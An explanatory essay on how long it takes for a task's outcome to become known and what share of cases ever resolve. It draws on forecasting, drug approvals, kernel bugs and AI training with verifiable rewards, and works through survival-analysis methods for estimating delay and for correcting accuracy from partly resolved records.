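# How long the truth about a task takes to arrive, and how much of it ever does

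## What it means for the truth about a task to arrive late or never

Tasks differ in how long it takes to find out whether an answer is right, and in how often anyone finds out at all. A pupil who adds two numbers can check the sum on a calculator within seconds, but the answers to many other tasks can't be checked for years, and some never can. People can estimate the length of the wait and the share of cases in which it ever ends. Both matter to anyone who wants to know how good a forecaster, a drug or an AI system is, because nobody can grade an answer before its outcome is known.

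In February 2026 the programmer Jeff Layton posted a fix for a memory error in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (Layton (2026), in *[PATCH] nfsd*). Michael Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, traced the undersized buffer behind the error to 2003. When a psychologist publishes an experiment that found an effect, others learn whether the effect is real when another laboratory repeats the experiment, perhaps ten years later or never. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the lymphoma drug Folotyn in 2009 on condition that a later trial verify its benefit, and in July 2026 the drug was still on the FDA's *Ongoing* list of unconfirmed approvals. People on the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the probability that physicists will reach the "island of stability", a predicted group of long-lived superheavy elements, by 2050.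 The community's figure on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* page was 36% in December 2024.

### Delay, resolved fraction and the resolution curve

*Resolution* is the event that makes a case's outcome known well enough to judge an answer. The *resolution delay* is the time from giving the answer to the case's resolution. For the kernel, the answer is the code, which a developer offers as working, and the delay starts on the day the code goes in. For a forecast, the delay starts when the forecaster states a probability, so the same question about 2050 has a long delay for someone who answers in 2024 and a short one for someone who answers in 2049.

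Since some cases never resolve, the delay alone does not describe a task. The *eventual resolved fraction*, written π, is the share of cases that would resolve if one waited without limit. Let G(t) be the share of those resolving cases that have done so by time t. The *resolution curve* F(t), the share of all cases that have resolved by time t, is then

F(t) = π · G(t)

Suppose 60 of every 100 research claims of some kind will eventually resolve (π = 0.6), and half of those 60 do so within three years (G(3) = 0.5). After three years, 30 claims have resolved (F(3) = 0.3) and 70 are still open. Of those 70, 30 will resolve later and 40 never will, so a claim still open at three years has a 30/70 chance, about 43%, of ever resolving. In general that chance is π(1 − G(t)) / (1 − F(t)), and it shrinks with time whenever π is below 1.

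The curve flattens out at π and never reaches 1 unless π does, which makes early readings ambiguous. If 20% of cases have resolved after a year, perhaps every case will eventually resolve and a fifth of them were quick, or perhaps only a fifth ever will and all of those were quick. An average delay does not resolve this ambiguity either. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) reports that a kernel bug stays hidden for 2.1 years on average, but that figure includes only bugs that somebody found, so it describes only G.

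π is also partly a fact about people. *DataPraxis* (2026), on generating data-analysis tasks for AI systems, reserves the label "unverifiable" for a claim that the data cannot settle; a claim whose feasible check somebody skipped does not earn it. The eventual resolved fraction makes no such distinction, and a finding that nobody bothers to test lowers it just as much as one that nobody could test. A rich enough fund for repeating experiments could therefore raise π for psychology without changing anything about the mind. Likewise *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which follows up the promises that firms make when they first sell shares to the public, keeps the verifiability of a claim apart from its outcome. A promise that one could check directly against an event may still end up "indeterminate" because the evidence is unavailable.

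### Effort, waiting and agreement

People who call a task "hard to verify" may mean that the check takes a lot of work, that no check is possible yet, or that competent judges would disagree about the verdict. A task can easily have one of these problems without the others, and each has a different remedy.

Effort is the labour or computing a check takes once everything it needs is available. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that solving a Sudoku or a 3SAT problem (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while checking a finished solution takes only polynomial time. Checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) saves much less work compared with computing it, even with a randomised test. Effort alone can delay a verdict. According to Lynch, Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher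 who found the kernel bug with an AI model, had several hundred more crashes that he had not reported because he had not had time to check them.

Waiting is different, because no amount of work ends it early. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this feedback latency and put it anywhere from milliseconds to years. Most real delays combine waiting with delay that could have been avoided. When the FDA's advisers looked at the plan to confirm Folotyn in 2023, they estimated that the drug would remain unconfirmed for about 20 years after approval, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). Some of that came from a late start, which the maker could have avoided. Some of it is the time that a lymphoma takes to progress in the trial's patients, which money does little to shorten. The kernel bug, though old,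 involved hardly any waiting in this sense, because the flaw was visible in the source code the whole time and nobody had looked at the right lines.

Agreement concerns whether a task has a single verdict. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling R* as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes, and splits the shortfall as 1 − R* = δr + δu. More information would close δr, while δu depends on taste and has no fixed value. Arithmetic has neither, medical diagnosis has δr because more tests can help, and creative writing has δu. The split is useful, but it leaves out time. Majumdar's resolvable information already exists and somebody could supply it. The question about 2050 fits neither term, because its answer is not a matter of taste and does not exist yet.

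Agreement doesn't guarantee truth. *VADE* (2026) describes a procedure for turning professional documents into tasks for AI agents. Even when two analyses match, a reviewer checks the evidence again, because both may rest on the wrong period or the wrong version of a source. Forecasting sites try to secure agreement in advance. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus specifies each question so that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes count.

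The four opening cases differ on each of these.

| Case | Work of the check | Wait that work cannot remove | Would judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug | Little, once someone points to the line | Almost none | Yes |
| Published finding | A new experiment | The length of the experiment | Often not, if the repeat gives a weaker effect |
| Cancer drug | A large trial | Years of following patients | Mostly, once they settle what to measure |
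| Island of stability by 2050 | Reading the physics news | Until it happens, or until 2050 | Depends on the wording |

### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, connects verifiability to machine learning. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he spells that out in five conditions:

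1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The argument behind the law is that a neural network learns quickly when it gets a clear signal on every attempt, because it can make many useful adjustments in a short time. As evidence, Wei points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence a good deal, because it leaves few hard-to-verify tasks to compare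 with.

Wei's "objective truth" amounts to agreement, and his "fast to verify" combines effort and waiting. His examples of tasks that take longer to verify than to answer include both kinds of delay. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it because of the effort involved, but the facts already exist, so a bigger team would finish sooner. A novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes a moment to propose and years to verify for a general population, and nearly all of that time is waiting. Weighing the participants and counting the deaths is a modest job, but it cannot start until people have lived on the diet for long enough.

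Wei's remedy for slow checks is to write an answer key or a good set of test cases beforehand, after which each check is trivial. This reduces the effort of checking, but nobody can write the answer key for the diet in advance. Scalability, Wei's third condition, doesn't help either, because testing a thousand diets at once wouldn't produce the first result any sooner. So a task can be scalable, low in noise and objective and still have a delay of ten years.

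None of the five conditions covers π either. There is presumably a fact about whether a particular patient would have lived as long without Folotyn, but waiting will never reveal it.

### One-sided resolution

An input that crashes a program proves that it has a defect, but no number of inputs that work proves that it has none, because that claim also covers cases nobody has examined. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about software testing around 1970. *Falsifiable, Not Verifiable* retells a long-standing example from the philosophy of science, in which a million white swans can't prove that all swans are white but a single black one refutes it. A mathematical proof can rule out defects of a stated kind, but only relative to a written specification, which may be wrong.

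Claims that something exists have the opposite asymmetry. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) covers tasks that AI agents carry out at a computer's command line. If one agent passes a task honestly, the task is feasible. If every agent fails, the task may be too hard for them or broken, and a score of zero does not show which. The study then uses other evidence, starting with the task author's reference solution. If that fails too, the study labels the task "broken oracle".

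When resolution is one-sided, π depends on the error rate. Suppose a share q of all programs have a serious defect and people eventually find a share d of those defects. Only the defective programs can resolve, so π = q · d. A π of 8% might mean that 10% of programs are defective and people find four in five of the defects, or that 20% are defective and people find two in five. A short list of known bugs may therefore mean that programmers made few mistakes or that testers missed many. Every resolved case is a failure, so the success rate among resolved cases would be zero whatever the quality of the code.

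A deadline lets a question be settled even if the event in question never happens, but before the deadline such a question can resolve in only one direction. On Metaculus, "Will we reach the island of stability by 2050?" can resolve yes on any day, but no only after the date has passed. *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* can resolve no at any time, but yes only in 2050, and only if no large worldwide conflict has broken out. A deadline also works only if somebody can tell what happened. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* allows the label "not delivered" only once a promise has fallen due, and even then does not treat missing evidence alone as a failure.

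### Rewards and scores that need an outcome

Much current training of language models relies on tasks whose answers a program can check almost at once. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, the model writes an answer to a prompt and receives a fixed reward (10 points in that work) if a program accepts the answer, and nothing otherwise. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The prompts, about 30,000 in all, were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions that a program can test whether the model followed. When the researchers relaxed the penalty, the model drifted further and its average score over all tests typically fell, so a correct check does not by itself prevent overtraining. Checks also err. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025),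 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones. In the terms above, RLVR admits only tasks with a delay close to zero and a π of 1. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, similarly requires that a program be able to check every task, which rules out requests such as making a game "more fun".

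A probability should be scored rather than accepted or rejected, because a forecast of an 80% chance of rain is not simply false if it stays dry. The two usual scores are each calculated from the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The *Brier score* is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event forecast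 at 0.99 does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1. The log score is −4.61, and it would fall without limit as the forecast approached certainty.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1 or hedging to 0.6 worsens the expected score to 0.2.

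Neither formula can be calculated until o has a value. The community's 36% forecast on the island of stability will get a Brier score of 0.41 if the answer is yes and 0.13 if it is no, and nobody can know which until the question resolves. Metaculus had the same problem when it asked for forecasts of world statistics 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. According to *metaculus launches the forecasting our world in data project*, the prizes at one and three years were for accuracy, and those at the longer horizons were for "cogent analysis".

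## Estimating the delay and the resolved fraction from unfinished records

Any estimate of how long a kind of question takes to resolve has to use records in which many cases are still open, because some cases will never resolve, however long one waits. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends with patients still alive, and their methods apply almost unchanged if resolutions are treated as deaths and open cases as survivors.

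### Keeping the record

The estimate depends heavily on decisions that people make before there are any outcomes to look at. The procedure runs in this order:

1. Decide which event starts the delay and which event counts as resolution, and write both down.
2. Enter every case in the log on the day it starts, whether or not anyone expects it to resolve.
3. Record the dates: the start, the end if there was one, how the case ended, and for an open case the last day on which somebody checked.
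4. Estimate the resolution curve from all the cases, including the open ones.
5. Report the curve along with its uncertainty and the time at which the evidence runs out.

Two teams studying the same field can report very different delays if they choose different events to mark the start and end. For a published finding, the end might be the day another laboratory finishes repeating the experiment or the day its paper comes out, perhaps a year later.

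Logging cases when they start avoids a bias that comes from collecting resolved cases and looking back at when they began. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls these two designs forward and backward cohorts, and recommends the forward design where possible. The paper covers delays such as the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. When an epidemic is growing, most infections are recent, so a backward cohort contains too many short delays, and when it is shrinking, the cohort contains too many long ones. A backward cohort would also contain too many short delays for any task that people attempt more often each year.

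The date of the last check matters because an open case is known to be open only up to that day. If nobody has looked at it since March, it may have resolved in April. Regular checks have a milder version of this problem, called interval censoring. A monthly check shows only that the case resolved at some point in the past month. Charniga and colleagues advise always adjusting for this, and warn that using the middle of the interval as the resolution date can bias the estimate.

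Follow-up also needs to stay equally thorough over time. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a transplant trial that followed 48 patients actively for one year and passively after that, for up to 1.6 years. The full data showed little sign of a group of long-term survivors, but cutting the data off at one year reversed that conclusion.

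### Counting the open cases

Suppose a team answers 40 new questions on 1 January of each year from 2023 to 2025, and closes its record at the end of 2025.

| Start | Cases | Years followed | Resolved in 1st year | Resolved in 2nd year | Resolved in 3rd year | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| 2024 | 40 | 2 | 12 | 7 | – | 21 |
| 2025 | 40 | 1 | 12 | – | – | 28 |

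Of the 120 questions, 53 have resolved, but this 44% is too low an estimate of the share that resolves within three years. It treats the 49 open cases from 2024 and 2025 as if they had stayed open for three years, although none has been observed for that long. Leaving those 49 out gives 53 of 71, or 75%, which is too high because it keeps the quick cases from 2024 and 2025 and drops the slow ones. Early survival statistics had both problems, according to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*.

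The 49 cases are *censored*: their delays are longer than one or two years, and nobody knows by how much. In 1958 Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, described the standard way to use such cases. Each one counts for as long as somebody watched it and then drops out of the calculation. Let n be the number of cases that are open at the start of a year and under observation during it, and let d be the number of those that resolve in that year. The share that gets through the year without resolving is 1 − d/n, and the share still open after t years is the product of these factors:

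S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n), and F(t) = 1 − S(t)

| Year after the answer | Open and observed (n) | Resolved (d) | 1 − d/n | Still open, S | Resolved, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 36 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 56 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.45 | 55% |

So the estimate is that 55% of cases are resolved by year three. The 2025 cases count only in the first row, which is why n falls from 120 to 56 although only 36 cases resolved. With exact dates, the method treats each resolution as a separate step, so the cases don't need to be grouped by year.

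The 2023 cases alone also give 55%, as 22 of those 40 resolved. Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate. Using all the cases gives a more precise estimate. Their approximate variance for S(t) is S(t)² · Σ d/(n(n − d)), which here gives 0.2025 × 0.01746 = 0.0035, or a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs from 43% to 67%, against 40% to 70% with the 2023 cases alone. The 120 cases give the same precision as 70 cases followed for the full three years.

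All this assumes that how long the team could watch a case has nothing to do with how long the case takes to resolve. Kaplan and Meier say that this "deserves careful scrutiny", and give the example of a change in surgical technique five years before the analysis. Only recent patients benefit from the change, and they also have the shortest follow-up. Kaplan and Meier suggest making a separate estimate for each group of cases with the same follow-up and comparing the estimates. Among the team's cases, 12 in every group resolved in the first year, so this check gives no sign that the assumption fails. But the assumption can't be checked if the record contains only the observed times and whether each case ended or dropped out. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model with independent losses can always reproduce such a record, and so can many models without independence.

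### Why the end of the curve does not give π

The curve reaches 55% after three years, which gives only a lower bound on π, the share that would ever resolve. Kaplan and Meier leave the curve undefined after the last observation if that observation is a loss. After that, the share still open can be anywhere between zero and its last value, so F lies between 55% and 100%. They give the example of a sample in which half the items die within a day and the other half are alive after 1,000 days, and say that one should report 50% survival at 1,000 days, not at infinity.

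The example might continue with no case resolving after its third year, or with 10% of the cases still open resolving in each later year.

| Years after the answer | No further resolutions | 10% of open cases each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 55% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 55% | 78% |
| 20 | 55% | 92% |
| No limit | 55% (π = 0.55) | 100% (π = 1) |

The team's data are equally probable whether π is 0.55, 1 or any value in between. A case that resolved in its second year has probability F(2) − F(1), and a case still open after two years has probability 1 − F(2). The probability of each of the 120 records depends only on F(1), F(2) and F(3), which are the same in both columns.

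More time would help, though slowly. If 10% a year were right, there would still be a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) that none of the 18 open cases from 2023 resolved in their fourth year. After three more years, the team would have watched about 54 cases through a fourth year, assuming the earlier rates hold. If none of them resolved in that year, a steady 10% would be hard to believe, since it would give that result only 0.3% of the time (0.9⁵⁴). But the result would be consistent with a steady 1%, which would give it 58% of the time (0.99⁵⁴), and π would still be 1 at that rate.

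### Mixture cure models

A *mixture cure model* estimates π and G together. It originated in cancer research around 1950, as a way to describe a population in which some patients are cured and will never relapse. In the notation used here it is

S(t) = (1 − π) + π · (1 − G(t))

which is F(t) = π · G(t) rearranged. Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021), in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data*, write the same thing as F* = pF. Readers of this literature should check what p means, because Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, use p for the share that is cured, which is 1 − π.

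To fit the model, one assumes a family of shapes for G, then chooses the member of that family and the value of π that make the records most probable. A case that resolved in year t contributes a factor of π(G(t) − G(t − 1)) to the likelihood, and a case still open after t years contributes 1 − πG(t). An open case can therefore count partly as one that will never resolve and partly as one that is slow to resolve. Engineers use the same likelihood to train models on outcomes that arrive late.

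In the example, suppose that every case that will ever resolve has the same chance of doing so in each year it is open. The best fit then has π at about 0.65, with 47% of the remaining resolvable cases resolving each year, and it matches the estimated curve to within one percentage point in all three years. But the data are equally consistent with 0.55 and with 1, so the value of 0.65 comes from the assumed shape, even though software would probably report a confidence interval with it. If some cases resolve quickly and others take decades, the assumption is wrong, and we could not tell from the first three years of data.

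Mudunkotuwa and colleagues separate two kinds of identifiability, the property that only one set of values can be right. The formula is identifiable for common shapes of G, because no two pairs of π and G produce the same complete curve. Identifying π and G from data also requires *sufficient follow-up*, which means that the longest possible follow-up is at least as long as the longest possible delay among cases that resolve. If it is shorter, the cases still open at the end are a mix of those that will never resolve and those that are merely slow, and the data are not enough to distinguish them.

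Maller and Zhou showed in 1992 that, under sufficient follow-up, the height of the Kaplan–Meier curve at the last observation is a consistent estimate of the share that ever resolves, meaning that it approaches π as the number of cases grows. With many of the usual shapes for G, including the one in the fit above, there is no longest delay, so no study could satisfy that condition. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, Yuen and Musta (2024) test for a weaker condition, which they call practically sufficient follow-up. It allows a small share of the resolvable cases, chosen by the user, to still be open at the end.

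### Testing whether follow-up was long enough

A long flat stretch at the end of the curve is the usual sign that resolutions have stopped. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give an example from a trial of treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, in which they followed the time to death, relapse or failure of the initial treatment for 261 patients in one arm. The last of these events came at 4.60 years, and the Kaplan–Meier curve then stayed flat until follow-up ended at 7.28 years, with 32.7% of patients still free of any event. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling.

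Maller and Zhou turned this impression into a test. If a study stops while events are still happening, the last event tends to fall close to the end of the record. The test measures the gap between the last event and the end of the record, then counts the events in a window of the same length ending at the last event. Many events followed by an equally long stretch with none suggest that events have stopped. In the leukaemia data, the gap is 2.68 years and the window contains 19 events. At least 10 are needed to reject the hypothesis of insufficient follow-up at the 5% level, so the trial passes.

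The three-cohort example would most likely fail. If the three resolutions in the third year came at 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75 years, the gap would be a quarter of a year and the window would contain one resolution.

A cure model gives a further check on the leukaemia data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues fitted one with a Weibull shape, which lets the rate of events rise or fall with time, and got a cured share of 32.2%, very close to the flat part of the curve. According to the fit, only 0.2% of the patients who would ever have an event were still without one at 7.28 years. A patient who was event-free at the end therefore had about a 0.4% chance of ever having an event. This number depends on the Weibull shape, but the flat stretch of 2.68 years and doctors' experience that five-year survivors rarely relapse both support it.

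Maller and Zhou test the null hypothesis that follow-up is insufficient, while Silva-Resende and colleagues test the null hypothesis that it is sufficient. Either hypothesis is hard to reject with few cases, so a small study would tend to fail the first kind of test and pass the second. The first kind is therefore safer for someone about to publish a value of π.

The test that Silva-Resende and colleagues propose subtracts the share of cases that never resolve under a fitted cure model from the share still open at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve. In the example the difference is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, and a positive difference points to insufficient follow-up. They also calculate how much more follow-up would be needed. Under the fit above, fewer than 5% of the resolvable cases would still be open after about five years. If instead 10% of open cases resolve each year indefinitely, reaching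 that point takes about 24 years. The calculation is therefore useful for planning only if there is already some reason to believe the assumed shape of the curve.

According to Silva-Resende and colleagues, short follow-up usually makes the never-resolving share look too large, because slow cases are mistaken for ones that will never resolve. That would make estimates of π too low. But simply raising the estimate isn't a reliable correction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at two follow-up times, in which the early cure-model estimates of mean survival differed from the later ones in no predictable direction.

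### Cases missing from the record

A censored case is in the record with an incomplete delay. *Truncation* is worse because the case is missing from the record, with no sign that it exists.

With *right truncation*, a case is recorded only once it has resolved, as in a list of fixed kernel bugs. If the team in the example had kept only its 53 resolved cases, 36 of them, or 68%, would have resolved in the first year. The Kaplan–Meier curve puts the first-year share of resolutions within three years at 0.30/0.55, or 55%. The list overstates this share because a case from 2025 could be on it only if it resolved within a year.

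One can correct the delay estimate from the list alone by working backwards from the longest delay. Of the 22 listed cases from 2023, 19 resolved within two years. Of the 38 cases from 2023 and 2024 that resolved within two years, 24 did so within one. Multiplying gives 19/22 × 24/38 = 55%, the same as before. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, a paper on late reports of HIV diagnoses, describes this as reversing time. The method needs the delays to have the same distribution from year to year, or some similar assumption. It also cannot estimate π, because the same 53 entries could come from 120 cases or from 12,000.

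The bias can matter in practice. Charniga and colleagues cite an analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic in which adjusting for right truncation raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. It also raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days.

*Left truncation* happens when recording starts late, so that cases which resolved earlier are missing. Suppose the team's log also includes 20 questions that were already a year old and still open when the log began. These could not have resolved in their first year, or they would not be in the log. If the team counts them from the day they were opened, the estimated share resolved in the first year falls from 30% to 36/140, or 26%. Kaplan and Meier instead count such cases only from the age at which observation began. Here n stays at 120 in the first year and rises from 56 to 76 in the second.

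### Annulled and abandoned cases

Some cases end without resolving. A forecasting site may annul a question because its wording turned out to be ambiguous, or a fire may destroy the only samples that could settle a research claim. Statisticians call this kind of ending a *competing risk*. Recording such a case as censored on the day it ended is a mistake, because a censored case continues and may still resolve.

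Suppose that of 100 questions, 30 resolve and 20 are annulled in the first year, and that of the 50 left, 15 resolve and 10 are annulled in the second. After two years, 45% have resolved, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate, treating annulled questions as censored, is 1 − (1 − 30/100)(1 − 15/50) = 51%. If 30% of the open questions continue to resolve each year and 20% continue to be annulled, the fraction resolved approaches 60%, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches 100%.

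*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes figures like the 51% as probabilities in an ideal world where the other endings do not exist. Someone designing a site that never annuls questions might care about that world. But even there, the 51% would be right only if the annulled questions would otherwise have resolved as quickly as the rest, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that nobody can test this kind of assumption. The assumption is also implausible for forecasting questions, because an ambiguous question would probably have been slow to resolve anyway.

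The right calculation is the *cumulative incidence*. It multiplies the share of cases still open at the start of each year, neither resolved nor annulled, by that year's d/n for resolutions, and adds up the results. Here that gives 1 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 45%. The method also works with censored cases, and it agrees with the Kaplan–Meier estimate if there are no competing endings.

When a project to repeat an experiment runs out of money, another laboratory may still test the claim, so the claim should stay open in the record for as long as somebody keeps checking whether it has been resolved. If the team loses track of the claim, it is censored on the date of the last check. It has a competing ending only if something has happened that permanently rules out resolution.

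### What to report

The core of a report is F at a few stated horizons, with an interval and the number of cases that started early enough to reach each horizon. For the three-cohort example:

| Horizon | Share resolved | 95% interval | Cases started at least that long before the record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 22% to 38% | 120 |
| 2 years | 47.5% | 37% to 58% | 80 |
| 3 years | 55% | 43% to 67% | 40 |

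The table should not give figures for the five- and ten-year marks, even if the curve seems to be heading there smoothly. The share of cases with a competing ending and the definitions of the start and end events should appear next to the figures it does give. Charniga and colleagues recommend giving both the adjusted and the unadjusted estimates if the record is right-truncated.

The median delay is the time by which half of all cases have resolved. In the example, the curve crosses 50% during the third year, though the intervals also allow the second year or some time after the record ends. If the curve hasn't reached 50%, the report should say so and leave the median out. The median among only the cases that ever resolve depends on π. It falls in the first year if π is 0.55 and in the third if π is 1. The mean has a similar problem, because a few very long delays can dominate it and the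 record cuts those delays off. Kaplan and Meier mention the option of a mean that counts each delay only up to a stated limit.

The report should give π as a range, from the last reliable value of F to 1 minus the share of cases that have already ended without resolving. That is 0.55 to 1 for the three cohorts, or 0.43 to 1 after allowing for the small sample. For the 100 questions with annulments, the range after two years is 0.45 to 0.70. A cure model can narrow these wide ranges only if there is evidence for its assumptions, such as a long flat stretch at the end of the curve. Knowledge from outside the record can also narrow them. For example, if every question in a set has a 2030 deadline and a clear rule for deciding it, all but the annulled ones will have resolved by then.

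## Correcting for which cases get resolved

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, and 40 of them are later resolved, 30 as right and 10 as wrong. The system was right in 75% of the resolved cases, but its accuracy on all 100 is 75% only if it was also right in 75% of the other 60.

- They may be unrelated, as if somebody had drawn the 40 answers by lottery. Statisticians call the open outcomes *missing completely at random*, and 75% is then a fair estimate for all 100.
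- They may be related only through things in the record. For example, answers about the near future may be easier to get right and also quicker to resolve. The resolved answers then include too many easy ones, but they are still typical of answers with the same horizon. The usual name for this, *missing at random*, is misleading because the selection is not random overall.
- They may be related even among answers that look identical in the record, perhaps because users complain about wrong answers and say nothing about right ones. The outcomes are then *missing not at random*.

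Suppose the record contains one useful fact about each answer, whether its horizon was short or long.

| Horizon | Answers | Resolved | Right | Share of resolved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Long | 50 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 75% |

### Reweighting

Long-horizon answers make up half of the 100 answers but only a quarter of the 40 that resolved. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each resolved answer 1/p times, where p is the probability that an answer of its kind resolves. For short horizons p is 30/50 = 0.6, so each resolved answer counts as about 1.67 answers. For long horizons p is 0.2, so each counts as 5. With 24 right answers at short horizons and 6 at long horizons, the weighted total is 24/0.6 + 6/0.2 = 40 + 30 = 70 right answers out of 100, so the estimate is 70%.

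The correction raises the standard error from about 7 percentage points to about 9, because ten long-horizon answers now represent fifty.

If people gave the answers at different times, the weights should also depend on the answers' age. In the three-cohort example of the previous section, an answer from the start of 2023 had a 55% chance of resolving by the end of 2025, and one from the start of 2025 had a 30% chance. The older answers would therefore get a weight of 1.8 and the newer ones 3.3.

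Reweighting adds the assumption that outcomes are missing at random once we know the horizon, so the 40 open long-horizon answers are right as often as the 10 resolved ones, and likewise for short horizons. It also needs *overlap*: every kind of answer must have some chance of resolving. If no long-horizon answer had resolved, the weight would be 1/0 and the resolved answers would contain no information about that half of the record.

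### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the open answers, one can still work out how much they could matter. Let a be the share of the 60 open answers that are right. The accuracy over all 100 is then

accuracy = 0.30 + 0.60 × a

| Assumption about the 60 open answers | Number of them that are right | Accuracy over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | 30% |
| As accurate as resolved answers with the same horizon | 40 | 70% |
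| As accurate as resolved answers overall | 45 | 75% |
| All right | 60 | 90% |

The extremes, 30% and 90%, are *worst-case bounds*, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. Unlike a confidence interval, they don't narrow as the sample grows, so 10,000 answers in the same proportions would give the same bounds. The distance between them equals the share of answers that are still open, 1 − F(t) in the earlier notation. It shrinks as more answers resolve, but never below 1 − π, the share that will never resolve.

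Such a wide range still rules out a claim that the system is right 95% of the time, but it is much less useful for choosing between two systems, since their ranges will usually overlap. People can often defend a narrower range for a, the share of open answers that are right. Someone confident that a is between 50% and 80% can report an accuracy between 60% and 78%.

### Probing the assumption

The record isn't enough to confirm that the outcomes are missing at random, because every value of a fits the 40 resolved answers equally well. But a drop in accuracy among later-resolving answers would be a warning sign. If 14 of the first 15 short-horizon answers to resolve were right, but only 10 of the next 15, the slower answers seem less accurate, and the 20 still open may be even less so. Steady accuracy would be mildly reassuring.

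A better test is to draw some of the open answers at random and pay to resolve them. If the team draws 15 of the 60 and finds that 6 are right, the estimate of a is 40% and the overall accuracy is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 54%, well below the 70% from reweighting. This estimate doesn't depend on why the first 40 resolved. Its standard error is about 8 percentage points, about the same as the reweighted estimate's, even though it rests on only 15 new outcomes. The draw has to be random because a team that picks the 15 itself will probably pick the cheapest to resolve, or the doubtful ones, as people may do when they choose which published findings to replicate.

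Suppose instead that 12 of the 15 can be resolved, 8 of them as right, and the outcomes of the other three haven't happened yet. Then a lies between 8/15 and 11/15, and the overall accuracy between 62% and 74%, before allowing for sampling error. The worst-case bounds are now needed only for those three cases, so the range is 12 points wide instead of 60.

### Questions that can resolve early in only one direction

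Questions of the form "will X happen by a certain date?" are a severe case of outcomes missing not at random. Suppose 100 such questions have five-year deadlines, and 30 of them will resolve yes at an even rate over the five years. After two years, 12 have resolved, all of them yes. The 70 that will resolve no are still open, along with 18 that will resolve yes.

This early-yes bias can reverse the ranking of two forecasters by Brier score, where lower is better. One forecasts a 90% chance of yes on every question, and the other forecasts 30%, which is the true rate.

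| Forecast on every question | Average Brier score on the 12 resolved after two years | Average Brier score on all 100 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Reweighting fails here because all 100 questions have the same horizon and a question whose answer will be no cannot resolve before its deadline. Only yes answers resolve early, so there are no early no answers to reweight. The worst-case bounds on the share of yes answers are 12% and 100%.

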